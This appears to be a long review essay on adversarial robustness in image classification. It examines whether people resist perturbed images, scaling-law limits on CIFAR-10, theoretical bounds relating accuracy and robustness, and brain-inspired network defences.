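Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted an altered digit as a success if at least 70% of the people who judged it agreed on the same new label. They then gave the relabelled digits to several networks:

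| Permitted change | Digits on which people agreed on a new label | Ordinary network agreed with people | Network adversarially trained at 0.3 agreed with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 pixels, by any amount | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |

*The last two columns cover only the digits that people relabelled. The first and third rows go beyond the changes that the adversarially trained network had learned to resist.*

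Hand-drawn changes succeeded more often than computer-generated ones, on 26% of digits at a budget of 0.3 and 88% at 0.4. By the usual measure, the adversarially trained network had 92% robust accuracy at 0.3 and the ordinary one had 0%. But on the digits that people relabelled at that budget, the ordinary network agreed with people more often. There were only about 20 such digits, so exact percentages for them mean little, but the researchers found the same pattern in a series of networks trained against increasingly large perturbations. The larger the perturbations a network had learned to resist, the less often it agreed with people on these digits. Even a network trained against changes as small as 0.1 agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did.

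The researchers also tested a classifier that was proven to give the benchmark's label to at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits that the computer altered at 0.4, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's only about 63% of the time. On the 50 hand-altered digits, its label matched people's 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the classifier's label stays the same, and for many of these digits the label should have changed.

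A benchmark can hide this problem because its test set lacks the images that would expose it. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial problem that has two features. The first is either plus or minus 0.5 and determines the true class. The second is either plus or minus 1 and almost always has the same sign as the first in the collected data, but only about half the time in the world at large. A classifier that uses only the second feature has nearly perfect robust accuracy on the collected data at a budget of 0.99. But changing the first feature by just over 0.5 reverses the true class without changing the classifier's output. The researchers suggest that the number of bright pixels in MNIST may be like the second feature, since it helps to identify an 8 in this dataset but would be a poor guide to digits in general.

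Training on rotated and shifted digits made the robust networks agree with people more often, because those networks could rely less on accidental features. Even with these digits, networks trained against large perturbations agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did.

In one sense, the benchmark's label for these digits is still right. MNIST images are almost entirely black and white. At a budget of 0.4, an ink pixel can fall from 1 to 0.6 and a blank one can rise from 0 to 0.4, so a program that treats everything above 0.5 as ink would recover the original digit almost perfectly. People see a different digit in the grey result. An image may therefore still contain information about its original class that people no longer see but a machine might be able to use. Whether the machine should use it depends on whether the task is to identify what was there before the attack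 or what the picture now looks like.

### Whether a norm of 30 is small for a photograph

Tramèr and colleagues give two examples using ImageNet photographs. They replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple through a change with an L2 norm of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry through a change with a norm of 22. Random noise with the same norms was imperceptible. Both norms are well below 30, the limit at which people in the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues chose the target animal about 60% of the time.

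A rough calculation helps estimate how large ε\* usually is, which two hand-picked photographs cannot show. The difference between two ImageNet photographs typically has a norm of about 130. If that difference is spread evenly over the picture, replacing a share f of one picture's area with the same area of the other produces a change with norm 130 × √f.

| L2 norm | Share of the picture that an attacker can replace | Square of that size in a 224 × 224 picture |
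|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05% | 5 × 5 pixels |
| 6 | 0.2% | 10 × 10 |
| 19 | 2% | 33 × 33 |
| 30 | 5% | 52 × 52 |
| 50 | 15% | 86 × 86 |

A change with a norm of 30 is enough to replace any object that fits in a 52 × 52 square with a different one. Changes of this size or larger are therefore not small in the sense that the benchmarks need, and a person who reports the new object is correct. At norms of 3 to 6, pasting can change only a patch too small to show a recognisable animal. Pasting is a crude method, however, and a computed change could alter the class with a smaller norm.

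Gaziv and colleagues found that blending a photograph with one from the target category barely changed people's answers at a budget of 30. This seems to conflict with the calculation, but blending spreads the budget over the whole frame, while pasting concentrates it on a twentieth of the picture and replaces that part completely. At a norm of 30, blending in a randomly chosen photograph left each pixel about 77% original and 23% new, so the new animal showed only faintly over the old one. People chose the target more than 10% of the time only when blends reached a norm of about 47, more than a third of the way to the second photograph.

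The failure of blending therefore isn't evidence that 30 is a small change, because whether blending works depends on the distance to a random picture of another class, while ε\* is the distance to the nearest one. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues had to search for that nearest picture and align it with the original before small changes worked.

An L-infinity budget limits how much each pixel can change, which rules out pasting in part of another image. But Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a patterned shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. They also cite a finding that changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people who labelled CIFAR-10 pictures. Some researchers had been trying to make CIFAR-10 classifiers robust to even larger changes, of 32/255. These budgets are at least three times the standard ones, which are 4/255 for ImageNet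 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

### A predicted ceiling on CIFAR-10

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, four researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory examined why the best robust accuracy at the standard CIFAR-10 perturbation budget had barely passed 70%, when classifiers label nearly all the unaltered images correctly. One possibility was that the networks were too small or had been trained on too few images.

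They adversarially trained a range of networks with between 6 million and 316 million adjustable weights. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they used image generators to make up to 300 million more. They then fitted a formula for the networks' loss on attacked test images, where a lower loss is better. For generated images as good as real ones, it has three terms:

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

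N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first term is the loss that a larger network would remove, and the second is the loss that more images would remove. E is the loss that remains when both are unlimited. The fit gave A = 6.69, B = 9.89, α = 0.24, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48.

Because the exponents are small, N must grow about 18-fold to halve the first term, and D about 20-fold to halve the second. Training computation is proportional to N × D, so halving both terms takes roughly 370 times as much computation.

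The researchers converted loss into accuracy with a straight line fitted to their own networks, approximately

accuracy = 1.26 − 0.75 × loss.

With unlimited weights and images the loss is 0.48, which gives 1.26 − 0.36 = 0.90. This is the predicted plateau near 90%.

The same formula shows why the trained networks fell far short of it. The best one had 366 million weights and trained on 500 million images, some of them repeated. Its generated images were slightly imperfect, which raises the last term. With a correction for image quality, the three terms are roughly 0.06, 0.075 and 0.565. They total 0.70, which gives a predicted accuracy of about 73%. The measured accuracy was 73.71%. The last term makes up about four-fifths of the loss, so a larger network and more images of the same quality could not have helped much.

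The researchers put human performance at about 90% and estimated that training a network to match it would require roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. That would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 about 3,000 years, and is around a billion times the computation in the researchers' best training run. Based on the fitted constants, such a network would score about 89%, slightly below the plateau.

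The plateau is an extrapolation to a loss of 0.48, far below the roughly 0.7 that the conversion formula gives for the researchers' best network, and the straight line may not continue that far. The researchers also fitted a second formula that treats image quality differently. It gave E = 0.52, which moves the plateau to about 87%. Both fits describe one family of networks trained the same way, so a different design or training method could have a different limit.

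### People tested on the images that beat the best network

If 90% is the limit for these networks, the remaining 10% could be a weakness of the networks or a fault in the benchmark. The Livermore researchers checked for a fault in the benchmark by examining the images. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three people classified all 2,629 attacked images, choosing among the ten classes and marking their confidence as low or high. They then classified the unaltered versions. The researchers also gave the attacked images to GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI, which labelled 44% correctly.

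On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, or 1,675 of the 2,629. To turn this into a score for the whole test set, the researchers assumed that people would have got the other 7,371 images right, as the network did:

(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%.

They then sorted the 2,629 images, counting one as valid if at least two of the four raters (the three people and GPT-4) labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images, about 7% of the test set. For 39% of these, or roughly 280, the network and a majority of the people gave the same wrong answer. The researchers call these images deceptive because they clearly show the wrong class. For example, one image of a horse came to look like a dog. The other invalid images were ambiguous, and people could not confidently tell what they showed.

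Removing the 727 images leaves 9,273 and changes both scores:

| | All 10,000 images | The 9,273 valid images |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 7,371 / 10,000 = 73.71% | 7,371 / 9,273 = 79.49% |
| Network's correct answers plus the average person's | 9,046 / 10,000 = 90.46% | 8,945 / 9,273 = 96.46% |

The gap in accuracy between the network and people is 16.75 points on the full set and 16.97 points on the valid images. Removing the invalid images raises the network's accuracy but does not narrow the gap.

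The attack may also create invalid images during training. After the weaker attack that the researchers used to train their networks, the same horse looks like something between a horse and a dog. Adversarial training requires the network to call that picture a horse. Tramèr and colleagues warn that this kind of training can teach a network to ignore changes that alter the class. The researchers who trained the networks do not say how many training images the attack affects.

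### What the 90% figure measures

The three raters were members of the research team. They knew CIFAR-10 well and knew from the instructions that the images were perturbed. Three people are too few to show how much a typical viewer would differ from them. The researchers have put some of the images into an online quiz so that others can add to the estimate.

The raters did not see the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly. People probably get most of these right, but surely not all. If they misread just 2%, the estimate would fall from 90.5% to about 89%. The attack did not cause all the errors on the other images, many of which were hard to begin with. The researchers report that accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions, so people must have mislabelled between 11% and 15% of the clean ones.

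Images were removed based on the raters' own mistakes, and removing the images people found hardest was bound to raise their score. The rise to 96.46% is therefore not independent evidence that invalid images are the problem.

The most important limit is that AutoAttack computed these perturbations to fool the network, so any that also fool people are transfer attacks. The researchers acknowledge this and describe the figure as a measure of how visible the correct class still is. People's accuracy under perturbations designed for them could be much lower. Judged by the benchmark's labels, 90.46% is therefore closer to an upper bound on people's robust accuracy at 8/255 than to an estimate of it. Perturbations computed on a network that processes images more like people do would probably mislead people more often.

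The match between the predicted plateau and the human score is also weaker evidence than it looks. The plateau depends on which formula the researchers fit, and the human score depends on an untested assumption about 7,371 images. The plateau is a prediction about future networks under attacks designed against them, while the human score comes from people viewing images that one existing network misclassified, so both could be near 90% for unrelated reasons.

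The deceptive images nonetheless affect the argument that human vision proves robust classification possible. Its first premise is that people keep giving the right label under every perturbation within a small budget. If the right label is that of the original photograph, this is false for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, because a few per cent of the test images look like something else to people after the attack. If the right label is what people see, they are not wrong about these images, but a classifier that agreed with them would score below 100% on the benchmark. Either way, people are not an example of a system with perfect robust accuracy on this test.

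### How far classifiers have come

In 2024, the Livermore researchers reported a robust accuracy of 73.71% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, beating the previous record of 71.07%. Their network also labelled 93.68% of unaltered images correctly.

ImageNet is harder because it has 1,000 classes, though its usual perturbation budget is half as large. Swin-L, a self-attention network, was the best of the four strong robust classifiers that Reznik, Sipper and colleagues used. It labelled 79.7% of clean images correctly and 62.3% under AutoAttack at 4/255. The weakest, a ResNet-101, scored 71.0% and 42.2%. These figures come from a random sample of 1,000 test images, so each could be off by about three points.

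It is unclear how many of the remaining ImageNet errors are invalid images. The Livermore researchers write that their finding needs testing on other benchmarks, and their 7% can't be assumed to apply to ImageNet. ImageNet pictures have about 49 times as many pixels as the images they tested, and the perturbation budget is smaller. Many of the classes are also similar, such as breeds of dog, so a change might turn one breed into another even if the picture still looks like a dog.

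The choice of classes matters a lot, as results on birds show. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, trained networks with several defences to tell 200 bird species apart in 224 × 224 photographs. Under AutoAttack, the best of them labelled 42% of the images correctly with perturbations of size 2/255, 27% at 4/255 and 8% at 8/255.

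### What people notice at benchmark budgets

Redgrave and Czajka also asked how large a perturbation must be before people notice it. They showed 330 people, recruited online, 50 images each. These were ten bird photographs, each shown unaltered and attacked at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. For each image, participants said whether it had been perturbed. The instructions had shown them an obvious example at 8/255 and a barely visible one at 1/255.

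Participants almost always missed the smallest perturbations, of 1/255. A majority spotted those of 4/255, and over 80% spotted those of 8/255. Four in five images were perturbed, but the misses at 1/255 show that participants didn't simply answer "perturbed" every time, which would have scored well at every size. Someone who glanced at a single picture without warning would probably notice fewer perturbations, because participants were looking for them and could compare versions of the same bird.

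Redgrave and Czajka conclude that small perturbations are more dangerous than larger ones, many of which a human operator could catch. In their tests, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified only 0.15% of the images correctly at a perturbation size of 1/255, where people see almost nothing wrong.

People can notice a perturbation without being misled by it. Most participants could see a change of 4/255, an L2 norm of about 6 at this picture size, while Gaziv and colleagues needed a norm of about 9 before people chose the target animal more than 10% of the time. So on large photographs, the perturbations found so far become visible at norms too small to change people's answers often. Telling a frog from a dog is also much easier than telling two sparrow species apart. Redgrave and Czajka did not ask participants to name the species, so there is no human score to compare with the networks' 8%.

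## What theory says about whether an accurate and robust classifier exists

People misread some attacked benchmark images, so human vision doesn't prove that a perfect score is possible. Mathematicians can instead ask whether, for a given set of labelled images and a perturbation budget, any rule gives every image its label and keeps that label under every permitted change. If such a rule exists, they can then ask whether it can be learned from a limited number of examples.

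### Distances between classes

If two images of different classes are so close that an attacker can turn one into the other, no classifier can be both accurate and robust on them. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, looked for such pairs in four image collections. For each image, they found the L-infinity distance to the nearest image with a different label, then took the smallest such distance in each collection.

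| Collection | Nearest pair of a test and a training image | Nearest pair within the training set | Attack budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet (nine broad classes) | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

*Distances are on a 0 to 1 pixel scale. The figures leave out a few duplicated or very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet.*

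On CIFAR-10, the perturbation budget is 0.031 (8/255), and the smallest distance between images of different classes is 0.212 (about 54/255). An attacker can therefore move an image less than a sixth of the way to the nearest image of another class.

From this separation, Yang and colleagues construct a classifier that is both accurate and robust. It measures the distance from a picture x to the nearest known picture of each class and chooses the closest class:

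$$g(x)=\arg\min_i\ \mathrm{dist}(x, X^{(i)})$$

Here X^(i) is the set of all pictures of class i. In CIFAR-10, pictures of different classes are at least 54/255 apart. If an attacker moves a horse by 8/255, the result is at most 8/255 from the original horse and at least 46/255 from every picture of another class, so the classifier still labels it a horse. The same argument works for any perturbation smaller than half that separation (about 27/255).

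The classifier in the proof requires the set of all pictures of each class, including the test pictures. Someone who has only the training set can't build it, because a new horse may be closer to a training picture of a deer than to any training picture of a horse. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on pictures outside the collections.

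Researchers have shown that neural networks can represent an accurate and robust classifier. When they also trained a network on the test images, it correctly classified 99.99% of attacked CIFAR-10 test images. An adversarially trained network that had not seen the test images got about 93% of attacked training images right but only 43.5% of attacked test images. The main obstacle was generalising robustness to new images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also identifies learning robust classifiers that generalise as the difficulty, and emphasises the amount of training data.

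This result does not depend on whether human vision is robust. People supplied the original labels, but the proof assumes nothing about how they would label a perturbed image.

### Errors that no classifier can avoid

Yang and colleagues look only at the closest pair of images. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) calculate the smallest error rate any classifier could have, even when some classes come close together.

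Suppose a picture of a cat and a picture of a horse are so similar that an attacker can change either into the same third picture. A classifier gives that third picture only one label, so it will be wrong about either the cat or the horse. Suppose we pair off as many cats and horses as possible in this way, using each picture once. Any classifier must make at least one error per pair. If there are 2,000 pictures of each class and 200 such pairs, it must make at least 200 errors on the 4,000 pictures, or 5%. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that some classifier achieves this bound. The best pairing can be found with optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible.

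They applied the method to pairs of classes, with 2,000 training images per class. Under L-infinity budgets, the classes were so well separated that the bounds were uninteresting, which agrees with Yang and colleagues. Under L2 budgets, the gap between the bound and the performance of adversarially trained networks widened as the budget grew. On CIFAR-10, training failed completely beyond an L2 norm of 1.5 (about 7/255 per value), although the bound still allowed a much better classifier.

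*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) extends the approach with further bounds that hold for every classifier. None of these bounds depends on how people see. But they treat a sample of images as if it were the whole class, and a larger sample could contain closer pairs.

### What people see between the sampled images

In MNIST, the distance between sampled images is a poor guide to how people label altered ones. The nearest digits of different classes are 0.737 apart. The usual perturbation budget of 0.3 is less than half that distance, so a perfectly robust classifier exists for these images. But when Tramèr and colleagues altered digits within that budget, people agreed on a new label for about a fifth of them.

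Both results can be true because the attacker can aim for any picture that people read as a different digit, and there are vastly more of those than the 60,000 images in the training set. The smallest change that makes a person see a different digit can therefore be much smaller than the distance between the nearest training images of different digits.

Yang and colleagues' classifier would also give the original labels to all the CIFAR-10 images that the Livermore researchers judged invalid. It would score 100% on the benchmark, but it would label the altered horse image a horse when people see a dog.

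The theorem therefore supports the claim that the distances between the benchmark's images do not prevent perfect robust accuracy as the benchmark scores it. This does not contradict the Livermore prediction of a plateau near 90%, which concerns what one family of networks can learn.

### A problem in which accuracy and robustness conflict

Other theorists have argued that making a classifier robust unavoidably makes it less accurate. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) supports this with an artificial problem that has two labels, +1 and −1. One strong feature equals the label most of the time, for example 90% in the lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023). Each of the many other features is only slightly related to the label.

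To illustrate the conflict, suppose there are 10,000 independent weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 when the label is +1 or −0.03 when it is −1. A single feature predicts the label barely better than a coin toss. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero, and the sign of the average gives the right label 99.9% of the time.

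An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.06 can move every weak feature of a +1 example down by 0.06. Their average becomes −0.03, the same as for a −1 example, so the classifier is wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 90% of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.06 can't turn 1 into −1.

No cleverer classifier escapes. Consider inputs whose weak features look like those of a −1 example. Let a be the probability that the classifier answers +1 when the strong feature is +1, and b the probability that it answers +1 when the strong feature is −1. Then

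error on clean −1 examples = 0.1a + 0.9b

accuracy on attacked +1 examples = 0.9a + 0.1b ≤ 9 × (0.1a + 0.9b).

The proof, which does not involve human vision, shows that robust accuracy is at most nine times the error rate on clean examples. A classifier that is 99% accurate on clean examples can therefore be right on at most 9% of attacked ones.

Yang and colleagues reply that real images differ from the artificial problem, where the two classes overlap and the result holds only if the largest allowed perturbation is at least twice the average of a weak feature. In the image collections, the classes do not overlap, and the largest allowed perturbation is much smaller than the distance between them. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic to image classification.

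That conclusion goes further than their measurements allow, because examples with different labels can be far apart in a sample even when the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is severe. The artificial problem is one such case. If someone drew 30,000 examples of each label from it, there would be about a billion pairs with different labels, and even the closest pair would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, over 60 times the budget of 0.06. The pairing method of Bhagoji and colleagues would therefore find no unavoidable errors in the sample. Yet no classifier can be more than 90% accurate on new examples under attack.

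Only experiments can show whether images resemble the artificial problem, and on CIFAR-10 the evidence suggests that robustness reduces accuracy less than researchers once feared. On unaltered images, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues was about eight percentage points less accurate than their ordinary one. The Livermore network, which trained on far more images, came within two points of the ordinary one.

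Bhagoji and colleagues also explain when a trade-off arises. They study two classes whose examples follow bell curves with the same shape but different centres. If the norm used to measure the attacker's perturbations matches the shape of the curves, the same classifier is best at every limit on perturbation size, so there is no trade-off. If it doesn't match, the attacker can erase any feature whose average is smaller than the limit, and the best classifier for clean examples is no longer the best under attack. The clean accuracy lost by making a classifier robust therefore depends on the norm, which researchers choose for convenience.

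### Predictive patterns that people ignore

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that real photographs contain a counterpart to the weak features, which they call "non-robust features". These are patterns that predict the class well but that small changes to the image can reverse and people can't make sense of. Training a network only for accuracy favors using them.

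In their best-known experiment, they perturbed each training image towards another class and labelled it as that class, so a picture that looked like a dog to people might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images alone. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts that the new network classified ordinary photographs well, although nearly all its training labels would look wrong to a person. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also help to identify real cats.

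In a second experiment, the researchers removed the non-robust features from the training images. Ordinary training then produced networks that were less vulnerable to attack but also less accurate on natural photographs, so the trade-off also appeared with real images.

Later work disputes how much of the problem these features explain. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) asks whether they are useful in the way natural features are, in which case a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes perturbations that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit irregular blind spots in one network. Fixing a blind spot should not reduce accuracy, but giving up a pattern that predicts the class does reduce it unless the network finds a replacement.

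Ilyas and colleagues assume that human vision is robust. They describe classifiers' vulnerability as a mismatch between a notion of robustness that people specify and the geometry of the data. They count a pattern as non-robust if it changes under perturbations that people consider harmless. Their experiments show that networks can learn from such patterns, but do not test whether people are entirely insensitive to them. The small preferences that Veerabadran and colleagues measured at 2/255 suggest that people have some sensitivity.

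### Fragility that grows with the number of pixels

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) attribute adversarial fragility to the network itself. In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, accepted for a leading machine learning conference in 2026, they compare the smallest perturbation that fools a network with the smallest that fools an optimal classifier. They prove that, for inputs with d values, the network's tolerance can be as little as 1/√d of the optimal classifier's, which is 1/388 for a 224 × 224 colour image.

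In one of their examples, each input is built from d hidden bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the last bit. The input is the sum of the columns of a d × d matrix of random numbers, with each column multiplied by its bit. Each column has a length of about √d, so the distance between inputs with different labels grows in proportion to √d. A classifier that gives a perturbed input the label of the nearest possible input can withstand perturbations that grow at the same rate.

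A linear network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs. For that output to be exactly right for every input, it must not depend on the other d − 1 bits, so the weights must point along the single direction perpendicular to all their columns. The last bit's column extends only about 1 unit in that direction, however large d is. With d = 10,000, the column is about 100 units long, but an attacker needs to change only the roughly 1 unit that the network uses. Gao and colleagues call this feature compression.

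They checked the prediction by training linear networks on inputs with 12 values. In the 18 runs that learned the task perfectly and used the expected direction, the perturbation needed to change the answer averaged 0.36 times the length of the last column, close to the predicted 0.33.

These results have limited implications for photographs because the main proofs assume random Gaussian data and linear networks with prescribed outputs. For non-linear networks, the paper gives a local approximation, and the large gap appears when the directions a network is sensitive to are random relative to the direction separating the classes. Adversarial training plausibly makes those directions less random, since the perturbations it produces look meaningful to people. Gao and colleagues note that a network sensitive to the right direction would not be fragile.

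The University of Iowa (2026) announced that deep networks are "fundamentally limited" on high-dimensional data, which is a broader claim than the theorems support. The theorems concern certain networks, and a robust classifier exists in every example the team proves, which favours the view that one is possible in principle. However, the optimal classifier may be impractical. In the example with hidden bits, it has to find the nearest of 2^d inputs, and checking them one by one at d = 100 would take about 10^30 comparisons. The proofs don't depend on human robustness, which appears only as motivation.

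### How many pictures a network would call a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as the set of all pictures that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. If the manifold for cats fills almost the whole space of pictures, any photograph of a dog lies close to a picture that the network confidently classifies as a cat.

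To sample the set, they start from a picture of random noise and change it step by step until the network is 90% confident that it shows, say, a cat. They repeat this up to a million times. They then measure how many dimensions the resulting pictures occupy, mainly by the participation ratio:

$$d_{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Each λ is the variance of the pictures along one direction. If the pictures vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 3. If the variances are 1, 0.1 and 0.1, the ratio is 1.44/1.02, or about 1.4, because one direction dominates. A second measure, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gives only a lower bound on the dimension of large sets.

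The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with about 10 for the photographs in one CIFAR-10 class. For an ordinary ImageNet classifier it was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, gave similar results, even for a caption of random letters.

Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers and found that the more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets. A classifier with 43% robust accuracy still had ratios from about 1,400 to 3,000, depending on the class, while the most robust classifiers averaged about 250. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, the ratios for deer, dog and horse were 80, 133 and 140, and people could recognise the sampled pictures for these classes. Nearly all the other samples looked like noise.

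They also found that the set lay farther from a random starting picture when its dimension was lower, as their geometric argument predicts. In a simplified model, where the set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a space of D dimensions, the squared distance to a random point contains the term (D − d)/6. For CIFAR-10 this term falls from 512 to zero as d rises from 0 to 3,072. The simplified model does not fully explain benchmark attacks. Even for a full-dimensional ellipsoid, their simulated squared distance is about 50, which is a distance of about 7, while an attack at 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by at most 1.74.

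The correlation with robust accuracy is also partly a product of the sampling. A fragile network becomes confident after a tiny change to the noise, so its samples are still almost pure noise. A million pictures of random noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly the figure reported for the ordinary classifier. The ratio therefore largely measures how far a picture must move before the network is confident, which is itself a form of robustness. For one class, the researchers also started from photographs and found that the distances closely tracked those from noise, so the link to attacks on real images is genuine. But the sampling effect makes the correlation weaker evidence that high dimension causes fragility.

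The assumption about people is more important. Salvatore and colleagues never asked anyone to label a picture. Their figure for people comes from the photographs in the datasets, while their figure for the network comes from every kind of picture it accepts. But people also recognise cats in drawings and very noisy photographs, so the set of pictures they would call a cat is larger than the dataset.

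Under a strict definition of dimension, human robustness means that the set of pictures people see as cats cannot have a dimension of 10. If people still see a cat after any sufficiently small change, every clear cat picture is surrounded by a small region of cat pictures that extends in all 3,072 directions, so the human set has the full 3,072 dimensions, like the network's. The participation ratio avoids this problem because it gives little weight to directions in which the pictures vary only slightly. A low ratio for people would mean that their set is thin in most directions, but nobody has measured it by sampling people's responses as the researchers sampled the networks'.

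This argument thus takes human perception as its low-dimensional standard and assumes that networks must match it to become robust. Salvatore and colleagues qualify one part of this premise, writing that networks are less robust than human vision "or at least" that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people. Even the best current classifiers are confident about enormous numbers of pictures that look like noise, and this part of the argument does not depend on the premise about human perception.

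## Classifiers modelled on the visual system

If particular features of the eye and brain make human vision robust, building those features into a classifier could make it more robust too. Researchers have tried this with features ranging from the noisy responses of neurons to the small movements of the eye. They can test the resulting networks with white-box attacks, which they cannot do with people, but the results depend heavily on whether the attack is adapted to the defence.

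### A simulated primary visual cortex

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eye. Many of its neurons respond to edges of one orientation and width in one small part of the picture. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) measured how well 30 networks predicted the responses of 102 V1 neurons in macaques. Networks that predicted V1 better also tended to be more accurate under very weak white-box attacks (correlation 0.85, or 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks).

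The researchers then replaced the first block of an ordinary network with a fixed model of V1 and trained the other layers on ImageNet as usual. The model processes a picture in three steps:

1. A bank of striped filters detects edges. The researchers drew the filters' orientations, widths and sizes from measurements of primate V1, and training does not change them.
2. Half the units imitate simple cells, which respond to an edge in an exact position. The other half imitate complex cells, which tolerate small shifts.
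3. Each unit's response receives random noise, to imitate the variability of real neurons. As in V1, the variance of the noise equals the average response. A unit with an average response of 0.324 spikes gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.57, so the noise is often larger than the signal.

| ResNet-50 network | Accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures | Accuracy under white-box attack |
|---|---|---|
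| Ordinary | 75.6% | 16.4% |
| Adversarially trained at 4/255 | 62.4% | 52.3% |
| With the V1 model, no adversarial training | 71.7% | 51.1% |
| With the V1 model but without its noise | about 74% | about 20% |

*Accuracy under attack is an average over attacks in three norms, with L-infinity budgets of 1/1020 to 1/255.*

The V1 model lost much less accuracy on clean images than adversarially trained networks did, but it nearly matched their robustness only against tiny perturbations. The largest L-infinity perturbation in the test was 1/255, a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. Dapello and colleagues report that their network's accuracy fell to 0% as the perturbations grew, and they acknowledge that adversarial training is still the strongest defence against the kind of attack used in training.

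Most of the gain depended on the noise. Trained without it, the network was only about four points more accurate under attack than the ordinary one. Noise can make a network look more robust than it is by disturbing the attacker's calculations, so the researchers averaged ten random samples at every step of the attack. When they switched the noise off after training, more than half of the gain remained. Randomness during the attack can't explain that remainder, so training with noise probably made the later layers more robust at these budgets.

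The networks with and without noise predicted V1 about equally well, although their accuracy under attack differed by 30 percentage points. Predicting V1 well is therefore not enough to make a network robust. A later version of the model for small images, in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024), left out the noise.

Other comparisons also give mixed results on whether more robust networks are more similar to the brain. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports that adversarially trained networks predict V1 responses better than ordinary ones. In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, adversarial robustness was the only measure of generalisation that predicted how well a network matched visual cortex on natural-looking images. But *Quantifying task-relevant representational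 similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that nine adversarially trained ImageNet networks were no more similar to macaque V4 and IT than ordinary ones were. The results may differ because that study compared the decisions that the responses would support, rather than how well one set of responses predicts the other.

### Training networks to match brain recordings

Researchers can train a network to classify pictures and match recorded brain responses at the same time, instead of building a brain area by hand. Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) did this with recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex (IT) in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*. According to the summary in *Monkey upload* (Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell, 2026), the resulting network resembled IT more closely, even for animals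 and images not used in training. It was also more robust to attack and agreed better with people's behaviour.

Even a classifier that copied the inferior temporal (IT) cortex perfectly might gain only limited protection from perturbations. Guo and colleagues found that individual IT sites were about as sensitive to perturbations as the units of adversarially trained networks, and concluded that the hope of gaining robustness by mimicking primate representations "might not be well-founded".

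It is also hard to tell whether the brain data matter, since any extra training objective can make a network less sensitive to perturbations. Jain and colleagues review earlier experiments in which random data with similar statistics helped about as much as real V1 recordings. In their own experiments, they matched a small network to V1, V4 and IT together, but tested it on blur, noise and other corruptions, not on adversarial perturbations.

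Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, studied networks, each trained to match human brain scans from one of seven areas along the visual pathway. The later the area, the more robust the network. Networks matched to random signals, or to brain responses paired with the wrong pictures, did not show the same gains.

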